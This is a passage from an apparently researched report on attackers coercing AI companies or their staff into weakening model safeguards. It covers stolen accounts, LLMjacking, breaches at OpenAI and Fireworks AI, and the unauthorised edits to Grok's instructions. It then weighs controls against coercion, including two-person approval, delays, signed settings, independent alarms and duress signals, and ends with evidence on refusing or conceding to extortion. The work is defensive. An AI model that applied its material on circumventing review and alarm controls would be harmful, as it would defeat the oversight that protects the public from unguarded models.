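Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the filters and account checks of a hosted service, and as Constantin notes, the developer can't recall the copies. On Moonshot's hacking test, V4.1-Flash, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 85.7%. An extortionist who forced Moonshot to hand over its unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1 Pro would therefore get a model that scores less than five points higher than a free one. Moonshot says that the best closed models remain ahead of its own, so an extortionist who wanted help with hacking would have more reason to threaten one of the companies that make those models.

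Criminals also steal access to other people's AI models, a crime that security companies call LLMjacking. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes attackers who built an AI agent to take over unprotected models and use them to steal login credentials and mine cryptocurrency. LLMjacking can cost victims up to $100,000 in a day, according to research by Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant cited in *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026).

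A stolen ordinary account gets the thief past the identity checks, but the filters and refusal training still apply. An account in a restricted-access programme is worth much more to an attacker, because stealing it gives the same access as extorting an exemption, without the negotiation. The security of these programmes therefore depends partly on how well approved customers protect their passwords.

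*AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief who has stripped the safeguards from stolen weights can also distribute the result widely. But running a large model is expensive. According to Constantin, Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has nearly 3 trillion parameters, the learned numbers in its weights. At one byte each, they need almost three terabytes of memory, more than a typical server with eight AI chips has. Someone with an exempt account can run the model on the company's machines instead.

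An attacker who chooses the easiest way to get a particular kind of help will consider coercion only when the other ways are harder. Making jailbreaks rarer or weights harder to steal therefore makes it relatively more attractive to threaten a company or its staff. Stronger safeguards should still reduce misuse overall, because many people can spend $100 on a jailbreak and few can run a successful extortion campaign. But the companies with the best safeguards have the most reason to prepare for threats. Judging by FAR.AI's tests, those companies were Anthropic and OpenAI in July 2026.

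### How much leverage attackers have had

Three researchers from the security company Hacktron AI broke into OpenAI in 2026, showing how far outsiders can get into an AI company. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026) reports that they began on 23 July with OpenAI's help forum, which runs on another company's software. They took control of the forum's server through a flaw in how it processed uploaded images. A second flaw, in OpenAI's sign-on system, gave them access to the ChatGPT accounts of people who used the forum, including OpenAI employees.

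One employee had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to the company's private code. The researchers used that connection to submit a harmless proposed change to OpenAI's main code repository, then stopped without reading any source code. Bradbury (2026), in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*, reports that they got from the image flaw to the code in less than 72 hours. OpenAI repaired its part of the problem about 14 hours after their first report and paid them $6,500.

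A criminal with the same access could probably have copied source code and private conversations, which would have given them leverage like that of Lapsus$ over Nvidia. The researchers did not show that they could remove a safeguard. A proposed change normally has no effect until someone approves it, and they did not try to get theirs approved or to reach the weights.

AI is also making such break-ins easier. The researchers used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to find the image flaw, but that model couldn't build a reliable attack on the forum software. When Anthropic released Opus 5, the researchers had a working attack overnight.

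The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) reports that in early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and copied details of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

The weights of a leading model would be the most valuable thing to steal. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of any model's weights as of December 2025. That finding is now partly out of date. In October 2026, intruders twice broke into Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that they took billing records, datasets and login secrets. According to 林, the company confirmed in November that the intruders had also accessed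 incomplete model weights.

An incomplete set of weights may be of little use, and Fireworks mainly helps developers run open models. The private AI models stolen from the drug company Novo Nordisk, also in 2026, probably included complete weights. There is still no publicly known case of anyone stealing the weights of a leading AI company's best model.

AI companies also hold other organisations' data, which gives attackers another kind of leverage. Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* reports that the intruders who broke into Fireworks obtained personal information about at least 7,870 people through Uber's account there, and that the workplace software company Notion lost transcripts of customers' AI chats. An attacker with such files could threaten to anger an AI company's customers as well as expose its own secrets. Fireworks believes that the group wanted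 access to AI models to use or sell, which would explain why it had little interest in changing anyone's safeguards.

Anonymous Sudan showed with its attacks on ChatGPT that outages can also give an attacker leverage. Threats against employees are less well documented at AI companies. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists extortion and bribery among the ways to steal a model's weights, and in July 2026 researchers at RAND described the ways to obtain AI companies' research secrets as "broad and human-centric". Both describe a risk rather than an actual case.

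## Controls that keep a coerced employee from removing safeguards

An attacker who fails to coerce a company can try coercing one of its employees instead. An engineer with the right access may be able to switch off a filter alone, and a support worker may be able to approve an account that should have failed its checks. A company can arrange its systems so that neither can act alone. This makes these employees less useful to an attacker, and it makes them safer if the attacker knows about it.

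### Bribes and threats

Lapsus$ and similar groups paid insiders at the companies they attacked. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that these recruits handed over passwords, approved the attackers' login requests or used their own access to do what the attackers wanted. In an advertisement, Lapsus$ offered staff at telecommunications companies up to $20,000 a week to carry out "SIM swaps", which move a customer's phone number to the attacker's SIM card so that the attacker receives the customer's login codes. It is unclear whether anyone earned that amount.

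At that rate an insider would make over $1 million a year, many times what a call-centre worker earns. Some AI researchers earn that much legitimately, so bribes may work better on the contractors and support staff who check accounts. An attacker who needs a senior engineer might have to use threats.

The Board also heard about threats to security workers. Some attackers published the workers' personal information online (doxing), recruited others to hijack their accounts, and made fake emergency calls targeting them and their families (swatting). The attackers wanted revenge, or wanted to stop investigations and silence researchers, not to change a product. But the same methods would work on an engineer who can change a product.

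Attackers have also posed as police to learn about the people they meant to extort. Technology companies may give police a customer's data without a court order in an emergency, and some members of Lapsus$ faked emergency requests to get it. They could use the data to take over the person's accounts and look for private photos. Researchers told the Board they were tracking at least 112 internet domains, some belonging to real police forces, from which attackers had sent fake requests. An AI company can secure an engineer's work laptop but has little control over the engineer's phone company or photo storage.

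Background checks don't help much against coercion. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, divide insider risk into means, motive and opportunity. To assess motive, they suggest looking at how a company vets its staff and who has broken security rules, but a coerced employee may have a perfect record until the threat arrives. Controls against coercion therefore need to address opportunity, meaning what the employee is able to do.

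### The unauthorised edits to Grok

Two incidents at xAI in 2025 show how little it can take to change a chatbot's behaviour. Neither involved extortion.

In February, users of Grok noticed that its instructions were to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, blamed an employee who had edited the instructions without first checking with a colleague, believing this "would help" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI reversed the change after users complained. Babuschkin said the system was working as it should because xAI had let users read the instructions.

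That description is generous, since users found the problem after it had gone live. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer quoted by VentureBeat, asked whether people could change Grok's instructions without review. Another commenter replied that of course they couldn't and that Babuschkin was doing damage control. If Babuschkin's account is accurate, one well-meaning person could change the instructions without review.

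The second edit came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok's reply bot on the social network X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's instructions and circumvented the company's review process for such changes. The company reversed the edit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

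xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions on the software site GitHub, to add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and to set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. It did not say who had made the edit or how they had avoided the review, so outsiders can't judge whether the new checks would have stopped it.

Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic remarks for a different reason. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot, made on the night of 7 July. This was apparently a mistake rather than an unauthorised edit. Obsolete code had given the bot extra instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. According to KEYT, a California television station, xAI said the update was active for 16 hours.

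Users found the answers from all three changes shocking and shared them widely, but the third change still lasted most of a day at a company that had just promised constant monitoring. A filter that had become slightly too lenient about chemistry would attract far less attention.

### How banks have dealt with the same problem

Bank employees who can open a vault have long been vulnerable to threats against themselves and their families. In the United States in the 1870s, burglars would break into a cashier's home at night and force the cashier to reveal the vault combination. James Sargent, a lockmaker, began selling a time lock that kept the vault shut until a set hour, even for someone who knew the combination. A gang then had to hold the cashier until morning, when other people would be arriving at the bank.

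A time lock protects the cashier only if the robbers believe it works. In 1876 the James–Younger gang ordered Joseph Lee Heywood, a bank employee in Northfield, Minnesota, to open the safe. Heywood falsely told them that a time lock prevented him from doing so, and one of them shot him dead. Because of his bluff, the gang left with almost nothing. If the bank had had a working time lock and the gang had known about it beforehand, they might have chosen another target.

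A rule that requires two people to act together can fail when attackers are organised well enough to coerce both. In December 2004 armed men took over the homes of two Northern Bank employees in Northern Ireland and held their families hostage. The next day both employees went to work as usual at the bank's cash centre in Belfast, and that evening they helped load about £26.5 million into a van.

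In February 2009 a gang in Ireland held a Bank of Ireland employee's girlfriend and relatives hostage and forced the employee to carry about €7.6 million out of a Dublin branch. Banks and police had agreed on a procedure for such cases, but the police learned of the robbery only after the money had left the bank. The employee believed that raising the alarm could get people killed, and a written procedure does little to change such a belief.

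These robberies are famous because the gangs stole so much. When time locks or shared keys deter a gang from kidnapping a cashier, nobody reports it, so these cases can't show how often such controls work. They do show how the controls fail, which is useful to a company designing its own.

### Two-person approval

With two-person approval, when an engineer submits a change that loosens a filter, the system holds it until a second authorised person has read and approved it. The software itself has to enforce this, because people can get around a review process, as somebody did at xAI in May 2025.

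Suppose that 20 people have the power to make a change and that an attacker has a 2% chance of coercing each of them. (These numbers and the others in this section are invented.) If any of the 20 can act alone, and the chances are independent, the attacker has a 33% chance of coercing at least one. If the change requires two people, the attacker's chance of coercing enough of them falls to 6%. Cutting the group from 20 to five, with two still required, lowers it to 0.4%.

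The true benefit is smaller because the chances aren't independent. A gang that can find and threaten one engineer can probably threaten another, as the Northern Bank robbers did. A company can make this harder by choosing the second approver at random from people in different cities and keeping the choice secret until the request arrives.

The second person may also approve a harmful change by mistake. A coerced engineer would describe it as a routine fix for a filter that blocks too many innocent questions, and most such requests are genuine. Reviewers who see dozens of them a week may stop reading closely.

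A company could add an AI model as a further reviewer, since a model has no family to threaten. But a coerced engineer may be able to edit the model's instructions or give it a false but plausible reason for the change. Coding agents could also weaken review if they can deploy changes that no colleague has read. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers report how much model-written code they deploy without human review.

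### A delay before safeguards are loosened

After two people approve a change that weakens a safeguard, the system delays it, perhaps for 48 hours, much like a bank's time lock. During the delay, it notifies everyone responsible for that safeguard. Any one of them can cancel the change, because stopping a change should take fewer people than approving it.

If somebody has a 5% chance each hour of noticing something wrong, delaying a change by one hour gives a 5% chance of stopping it, while delaying it by 48 hours gives about 91%. If nobody reads the notices, the change just happens two days later. Sending notices for every small adjustment would teach people to ignore them.

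The delay also makes a kidnapping harder, because the gang has to guard its hostages for two days while employers and relatives wonder where they are. It helps much less against someone who sends threats by text message, because that attacker can easily wait.

A coerced administrator could get around these controls by first setting the delay to zero. Changes to the delay and to the list of approvers therefore need to wait just as long as changes to the filter.

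### Signed settings

Approval and delay don't help if an administrator can log in to a server and edit the filter's settings there. To prevent this, a company can have its approval system attach a cryptographic signature to each set of settings. Servers can check the signature without the secret key used to produce it, and they refuse settings that lack a valid one. The company can also split the key so that signing requires, for example, three of five holders, who may be in different countries.

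The signature proves that the right people approved the settings, but their decision may still have been unwise. Nvidia correctly signed the driver that accidentally disabled its mining limiter, and it couldn't recall the driver because the signature never expired. Safeguard settings should therefore carry an expiry date and a version number, and the servers have to check both. Windows, by contrast, accepted Nvidia's expired certificates.

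Signatures protect only the files that the company thinks to sign. In July 2025, unwanted instructions reached Grok through old code, so signing the main instructions would not have kept them out. The program that checks the signatures also needs protection, because someone who can replace it can make it accept anything.

### Independent alarms

An alarm can catch a change that the other controls missed. Every minute or so, a separate system sends the model a test request that sounds dangerous but would be harmless to answer. The filter should block it. If the model answers, the system alerts people who don't report to the team that runs the filter. Ideally some of them work for another organisation, so that a manager under threat can't order them to ignore the alert.

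Frequent test requests would reveal within minutes that someone had switched off a filter for everyone. They would miss an exemption for a single account, because they come from other accounts. To find exemptions, someone outside the approvals team has to compare the accounts that are exempt with a signed list of those that should be. Doing this daily would limit a secret exemption to about a day, unless the attacker had also got a false entry onto the list.

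The alert has to go through a channel the attacker can't see. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Lapsus$ joined the channels where victims discussed their response. Once, the group took over a shared screen and deleted files or systems while the victim watched. Some organisations had set up a separate emergency channel, which the Board considered a mark of the most effective ones. One victim also locked its code against changes. An AI company that did this during an attack on its safeguards would need to allow changes that restore them.

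Alarms go off only after the safeguard has failed. By then, some users will have had access to the unprotected model for a few minutes, and an attacker who knew when to expect this could have requests ready.

### Duress signals

A duress signal lets someone under threat warn colleagues while appearing to obey. An employee might type a second password that seems to work normally, or use an agreed phrase in the description of a change. The system shows the change as complete but doesn't apply it, and silently alerts a small team that knows how to work with the police.

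This is the only control here that relies on the coerced employee's help. It gives a loyal employee a way to resist without openly refusing, but a bribed employee won't use it.

Sending a duress signal is also risky for a frightened employee. The attacker may know about the signal, watch the screen, or test whether the change has really happened. Regular practice would help, as would a rule against blaming employees who decide not to signal. Reporting a threat early is much safer than signalling in front of an armed attacker. Delaney and colleagues suggest training staff to recognise coercion and giving those who think someone is targeting them a confidential way to report it.

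The evidence from banking is thin. American legislators asked the Federal Trade Commission to study cash machines that would alert the police when a customer entered a special emergency PIN. Its staff reported in 2010 that no bank had installed the technology, so there was no experience to show whether it would prevent crimes. Silent alarms for bank tellers are common, but a teller uses one during a robbery at the counter, with the police perhaps minutes away. Deciding whether to raise an alarm is harder for an engineer whose children are being held in another town.

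### Automatic restoration

A company can also make every loosening of a safeguard temporary. The system restores the last fully approved settings after, say, 24 hours unless two people approve the looser version again. An attacker who wanted a filter off for a year would need 365 approvals instead of one, and a different pair of employees could be on duty each time.

Approvals that expire make use of a problem Schelling described, which is that a lasting concession requires a threat that remains effective. An attacker who has only a stolen file may not be able to force a new approval every day. One who can keep threatening an employee's family is better placed to do so, although each renewal gives the employee another chance to tell someone.

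Users keep any instructions they obtained before the company restored its safeguards, and a company that has published its model's weights can't restore them at all. The Northern Bank had more success after its robbery because within a few months it replaced its banknotes with new ones in different colours, which made much of the stolen money very hard to spend. An AI company can do something similar by cancelling the passwords and access keys that an exempt account has used.

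The approved settings also have to be stored where the coerced employee can't access them. Otherwise, the attacker could make the employee weaken the stored copy first, and the system would restore that weakened version every night.

### Quick to tighten, slow to loosen

These controls apply only to changes that weaken a safeguard. Loosening a filter takes two people and two days, but one person on duty should be able to tighten it alone. The company needs to do this within minutes when a new jailbreak spreads, and an attacker rarely gains anything from a stricter filter.

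A stricter filter can also do harm. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update meant to help its software detect attacks, and it crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, though many machines needed repair by hand. A rule requiring the company to wait 48 hours before removing a protective measure would have made the damage far worse.

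Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day and its filter normally blocks one in a thousand. A faulty update makes it block one in a hundred, so it wrongly refuses an extra 900,000 requests a day. Fixing this within an hour would limit the extra refusals to 37,500, but waiting 48 hours would raise them to 1.8 million. Some of those requests might come from doctors, or from security teams dealing with a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

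A company can avoid most of this by allowing one kind of loosening without delay: a return to the previous approved version. That version was in use until recently and had passed every check, so going back to it gives an attacker very little. The rule should cover only recent versions, because a filter from two years ago may be much weaker. Without this exception, a coerced employee could install an absurdly strict filter so that the company would switch off all filtering in the emergency.

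Sometimes the company has no good earlier version to restore. A filter can begin to fail because users have started asking about something new, such as an outbreak of disease. The company then needs an emergency procedure, for example one in which two senior people loosen the filter for a few hours and everyone concerned receives an alert. An attacker would ask for this procedure to be used. Making it harder to use strengthens the protection against coercion but leaves more legitimate questions unanswered. The right balance depends on the safeguard. A company might accept two days of wrongly refused questions about hacking but not two days of refused questions about a poison that a patient has already swallowed.

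### Whether to tell attackers about the controls

The death of Joseph Lee Heywood is a reason to publicize these controls. An attacker who doesn't know that an engineer can't disable a filter alone may threaten the engineer, and may not believe the engineer's explanation. Delaney and colleagues argue for keeping details of a company's defences against insiders secret, because they could help a malicious insider. They recommend sending such details to regulators in a confidential annex.

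The two aims are mostly compatible. A company could announce that nobody can loosen its safeguards alone or quickly, and keep secret who the approvers are, how the alarms work and what the duress signals look like. The announcement would give insiders little new information while showing outsiders that kidnapping one engineer is pointless, though a very determined gang might decide to kidnap two.

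### The people who can change the rules

These controls bind employees but not a chief executive or board that decides to comply, because the people in charge can order the approvers to approve, replace those who refuse, or have the whole system rebuilt. Some of the controls would still slow them down and make it likely that many employees found out. That may be enough to make a frightened executive reconsider, but an executive willing to dismiss people will eventually get the change made.

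Executives are also easier to find than engineers, and Scattered Lapsus ShinyHunters has already threatened executives' families. A company can limit what its chief executive can do alone, for instance by requiring the board's consent to remove a major safeguard. It can't limit the board this way, and the board's decision to refuse or give in is a matter of policy rather than software.

Disclosure can at least let outsiders find out about such decisions. After the May incident at xAI, Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, argued that AI companies should disclose when they have manually adjusted a model's behaviour, including after an "executive decision". This wouldn't stop a coerced executive, who would be unlikely to reveal the real reason for the change. But if a company had promised to disclose every such change and didn't disclose this one, its employees would know it had broken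 its promise.

### What the published plans cover

The largest AI companies publish safety frameworks, most of which deal with dangerous models and stolen weights. The relevant details for coercion are whether a framework mentions threats against staff, whether it protects the safeguards as well as the weights, and who may lower the safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective 8 July 2026) covers malicious insiders and the "unauthorized modification of models" but doesn't mention coercion. Its most demanding passage concerns future models that could automate AI research or greatly speed it up. Companies with such models should be able to argue that even insiders with the greatest possible access could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. According to the policy, this will probably require controls on employees "up to and including the company's CEO". Such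 controls would also give some protection against a chief executive acting under threat.

However, this is a recommendation to the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't promise to follow it alone. Its own plans for that stage include collecting records of all critical development work and using AI to search them for problems, including "concerning behavior by insiders". Such a search might well detect an employee who suddenly loosened a filter at midnight, whatever the motive.

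Anthropic also promises to keep its protections against help with chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now. The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" approve risk reports and make the final deployment decisions based on them. The board must approve changes to the policy, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body. The company must publish each new version of the policy by the day it takes effect.

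Temporarily weakening a safeguard doesn't necessarily require a policy change. Anthropic says it will either follow the practices described in its risk reports or report noteworthy departures, generally in a later report. Those reports appear every three to six months, so the public might not learn that a safeguard was off for a week until long afterwards. Staff can report a breach of the policy anonymously and choose who receives the report. A colleague who suspected that someone was under pressure could use this channel, though Anthropic did not design it for emergencies.

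In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its security standard for current models had to withstand. It reasoned that the main danger from weapons advice arises when large numbers of people can use an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak is more likely to cause this than a theft. Few employees could steal a model anyway. This argument is sensible for theft but doesn't address coercion. An employee who is forced to switch off a filter for everyone gives large numbers of people an unguarded model, which is the danger Anthropic was worried about. Delaney and colleagues quote the company's February 2026 risk report, which still put sophisticated insiders out of scope and said that defending against them needed more investment in security than Anthropic had yet made.

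OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is clearer about protecting safeguards from insiders. Delaney and colleagues quote its requirement that safeguards be robust to malicious actors, "either internal or external". A control that stops a malicious insider would also stop a coerced one. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decisions on the advice of an internal safety group, and the board can reverse them.

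Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 focuses its security measures on preventing the theft of model weights. Delaney and colleagues also cite its measures for models used inside the company, but these are for cases where the model itself might undermine human control. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 likewise addresses hacking and theft, and it leaves model release decisions to a leadership team. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 aims to stop a motivated criminal group from stealing the model, although the incidents with Grok earlier that year did not involve theft.

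The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires protection against insider threats. As Delaney and colleagues quote it, these include theft or sabotage "carried out by models". Signatories must also describe all their security measures to the AI Office. A regulator could therefore ask whether one frightened engineer could switch off a filter, though the Code doesn't contain that exact question.

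*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) is the fullest public treatment of threats against staff, though it is older than most of these documents. It lists 38 ways to attack an AI company, including bribing and extorting its employees, and recommends giving fewer people access to the weights and setting up programmes to detect insider threats. The report and its five security levels are about theft of the weights.

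Later work has kept some of this emphasis. For *AI Security Priorities*, RAND, the security company Irregular and others asked more than 20 leaders and experts what mattered most. Two of their ten highest-ranked priorities involve special hardware to protect weights and other sensitive components. Better staff vetting is also one of the paper's priorities, but it was not in the top ten. The experts ranked plans for responding to AI security incidents third for cost-effectiveness, and such plans could sensibly include instructions on what to do when someone threatens an engineer. The paper discloses that Irregular sells testing and auditing services that some of the recommendations would encourage.

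Delaney and colleagues come closest to covering coercion directly. Besides training and confidential reporting, they want companies to tell regulators whether sensitive operations need approval from several people, and how many employees can use versions of a model with reduced safety filters. An extortionist who wanted access to such a version would have to pressure one of those employees, so the number is a rough measure of how many people need protection. They also want the results of security tests that imitate an insider working with a powerful outsider. A company could easily adapt such a test to coercion by asking a volunteer engineer to try to switch off a safeguard without help, and timing how long it took anyone to notice. But these proposals come from a guide to writing reports, which no company has to follow.

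## Refusing, delaying or conceding, and the evidence for each

Approval rules and delays can stop one frightened engineer from switching off a safeguard, but a company's leaders can still decide to concede. They have more options than saying yes or no before the deadline. Nobody has publicly tested these options on a demand to weaken an AI safeguard, so the evidence comes mostly from kidnapping and ransomware.

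### Six ways to respond

A no-concessions policy is a commitment, made before any threat, to give extortionists nothing. The best argument for it is that attackers have no reason to make a threat if they believe the commitment. The policy also spares executives a decision they might otherwise have to make while afraid for their own families.

The main objection to a policy of refusing is that it may not deter anyone. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, argues that terrorists might ignore such a policy because they don't know about it, don't believe it, or want something they can get even if they are refused, such as publicity. An AI company can announce its policy and stick to it, but it can't stop a group like Anonymous Sudan from getting publicity. A single concession can also undo years of refusing. In the 1980s the Reagan administration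 secretly sold arms to Iran to free American hostages in Lebanon. Some hostages came home, but the kidnappers seized others.

A company that judges each threat separately can treat a demand for an apology, which would do little harm, differently from a demand to drop a biological-weapons filter, which could lead to many deaths. But an attacker who thinks the company can be persuaded will make the threat as painful as possible. The people judging it will also be tired, and will know more about the company's losses than about anyone else's. One compromise is to decide in advance what the company will never give up, such as its best model's weights and its safeguards against mass-casualty weapons, and to judge other demands case by case.

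Police negotiators usually delay. In Faure's (2015) account, they first listen to gather intelligence, then spend a long phase agreeing with the other side on what to discuss, and finally haggle over details, when the authorities may cheat by handing over counterfeit money or broken equipment. During the talks, a company can change passwords and warn customers so that the stolen files do less damage if they are leaked.

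But delay helps a company only if it uses the time, because hackers are harder to wear down than a gunman in a surrounded building. Dolnik (2003) points out that many techniques that work in a siege don't apply to kidnappings, because the police don't know where the kidnappers are. The police don't know where hackers are either, and hackers lose almost nothing by waiting. Some also increase their demands over time. In September 2026, ShinyHunters reportedly broke into the website of a rival gang, Cl0p. It demanded money and a public apology and warned that its demands would grow every 24 hours, according to *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026).

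Early disclosure, in which the company announces the theft before the attacker does, reduces the leverage of an attacker who is offering silence. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) calls open communication with clients "the antidote to the pressures of cyber extortion". However, an announcement gives an attacker who wants publicity what it wants, and it does not help customers whose secrets are in the stolen files.

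In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said that criminals had bribed overseas support workers to copy customer data and had then demanded $20 million. Coinbase refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction. A reward gives accomplices a reason to betray each other, and Coinbase's attackers had relied on several. But convictions take months or years, so a reward can't remove a threat with a deadline only days away. An arrest followed in India in December 2025, but there is no public sign that the reward led to it. Refusing was also expensive. Coinbase promised to repay customers whom the criminals had tricked, and it estimated its total costs at $180 million to $400 million.

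The last option is to concede temporarily when lives are at risk, and reverse the concession once people are safe. Attacks on hospitals are one reason to consider it. Veeam, which sells backup software and owns Coveware, cites research in which deaths rose by 35% to 41% at hospitals hit by ransomware. Jenkins describes a similar approach to airline hijackings, in which the standard response to a demand for a new destination was once to comply, land the plane and deal with the hijackers afterwards.

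After hijackers used planes as weapons on 11 September 2001, governments had to consider shooting hijacked planes down. Complying temporarily is reasonable only if what the attacker gets can't kill more people than the concession protects. An apology or a looser rule on swearing meets that condition, but an unfiltered model that could help someone make a pathogen may not.

### Whether refusing prevents kidnappings

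*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) makes the best statistical case for refusing. It compares kidnappings of citizens from three groups of countries: the United States and Britain, which publicly refuse to pay; the European Union without Britain; and ten "concessionaire" countries that reportedly do pay, including France, Germany, Italy and Switzerland.

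They used a Bayesian Poisson changepoint model, which treats the number of kidnappings in a period as a random count around an underlying rate and allows that rate to jump at dates estimated from the data. They then estimated how the rate responded when terrorists won concessions. Between 2001 and 2013, these concessions encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. Between 1978 and 2013, the increase was 26% to 57%.

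These percentages apply to small numbers. Jenkins counts 356 Americans kidnapped by terrorists and similar groups from 1970 to 2016, or about eight a year. An 87% rise from that level would mean about seven more victims a year.

The groups of countries also differed less than their labels suggest. Jenkins reports how often kidnappers won a concession in each:

| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
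|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without the UK | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten concessionaire countries | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Even for Americans and Britons, about one case in ten ended in a concession, sometimes made by another government. The study therefore compares countries that concede occasionally with countries that concede about twice as often, and it can't show what would happen if everyone always refused. Eight of the ten concessionaires were also EU members, so the results for concessionaires and for EU members don't confirm each other independently.

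Other researchers found no deterrent effect. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* counted Western hostages taken since 2001 and found 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 Britons. If refusal protected people, the American and British figures should be low. Jenkins also cites a 2015 West Point study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton, which concluded that jihadist groups mostly seize whoever is within reach.

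The findings conflict partly because the researchers asked different questions. A count by nationality can't show how many Americans kidnappers would have taken if Washington had paid, or how many Americans were in dangerous places to begin with. Brandt and his colleagues tried to estimate what would have happened otherwise, but their answer depends on whether anything else changed at the same time. Jenkins suggests one such change, noting that al-Qaeda's kidnappers were active in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans.

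Both results could also be true. If ransoms fund more kidnappings across all nationalities, concessions will raise the total without changing each nationality's share. Refusing would then give a company little protection as long as other companies keep paying the same criminals.

Jenkins thinks there is better evidence that concessions encourage kidnappings than that refusals deter them. Brazil freed 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador in 1969. It freed 40 for the German ambassador the next year and 70 for the Swiss ambassador. But kidnappings also continued in Uruguay, whose government refused. In Argentina, the government's hard line led guerrillas to kidnap corporate executives instead. They first demanded that the executives' employers pay for food for the poor, and later demanded millions in cash. If AI companies' leaders became impossible to coerce, attackers might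 similarly target contractors or cloud providers.

In Jenkins's view, catching the kidnappers and breaking up their groups ended kidnapping waves. That favours cooperating with the police, and perhaps offering a reward like Coinbase's, over any particular bargaining position.

Refusal also puts hostages at greater risk. According to New America, 81% of EU hostages held by jihadist groups went free, compared with 33% of Britons and 25% of Americans. In Loertscher and Milton's data, the groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of other Westerners. Some of that gap probably reflects hatred of the United States rather than its ransom policy. Still, anyone who recommends a no-concessions policy should expect worse outcomes for the people already in danger.

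#### Italy's freeze on families' assets

An Italian law of March 1991 allowed the authorities to freeze the assets of a kidnapped person and their close family, so that relatives couldn't raise a ransom. Kidnapping for ransom largely disappeared from Italy in the following years, and politicians often credited the law.

That is doubtful, because most of the fall in kidnappings came years before the freeze. In *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, a study of the Calabrian mafia and other gangs, Barbieri and Mete (2021) built a database from police records and earlier research. Italy had 511 kidnappings from 1974 to 1984, about 46 a year, and only 102 from 1985 to 1994, about ten a year. Barbieri and Mete consider the law one factor among several. Mafia groups were also moving into the drugs trade, and public anger had made kidnapping an election issue and pushed the state to act.

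Vannini, Detotto and McCannon (2019), in *Ransom Kidnapping*, are more positive about such measures. They write that limiting a family's ability to pay makes kidnapping less frequent, but warn that it may affect how long victims are held and how many die. The two views are compatible if the freeze sped up a decline that had already begun, though so few cases were left to prevent that it's hard to say by how much.

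*Evidence of marginal deterrence* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2015) examined Italian kidnappings from 1960 to 2012 and found that deaths became more common after Italy raised the penalty for kidnapping. A kidnapper who already faced a very long sentence had less to lose by killing the victim. The death rate fell again when Italy later raised the penalty for murder. An extortionist who can't get what they asked for may likewise do something worse, so a company that makes concessions impossible should still leave the attacker a reason to stop.

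### What ransomware victims do

Most organisations now refuse to pay. Coveware reports that nearly 80% of its cases in the third quarter of 2026 ended without a payment. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports that just under 21% of the security company GuidePoint's clients paid, down from 50% a year earlier, though this is only about six payments in 29 cases. Check Point's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026* (2026) puts the payment rate at about 23%, compared with 85% in 2019. *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (Trent, 2026) cites two broader estimates, 31% from Verizon's 2026 report and about 28% for 2025 from the blockchain analysts Chainalysis.

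Sophos (2026) is the outlier, with 48% of victims paying, but its survey counted only those whose data the attackers had encrypted. These organisations were paying to regain the use of their files, not only for a promise of silence.

Fewer payments haven't obviously led to fewer attacks. Pogorelec reports that gangs listed a record 2,830 victims on their leak sites in the third quarter of 2026, and that 42 gangs appeared for the first time. But leak sites mostly list organisations that haven't paid. If 1,000 victims face demands and half pay, about 500 are listed. If only 20% pay, about 800 are listed, which is 60% more with no increase in attacks. The record count is therefore weak evidence that refusing to pay has failed to discourage criminals, and no evidence that it has succeeded.

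#### Paying twice

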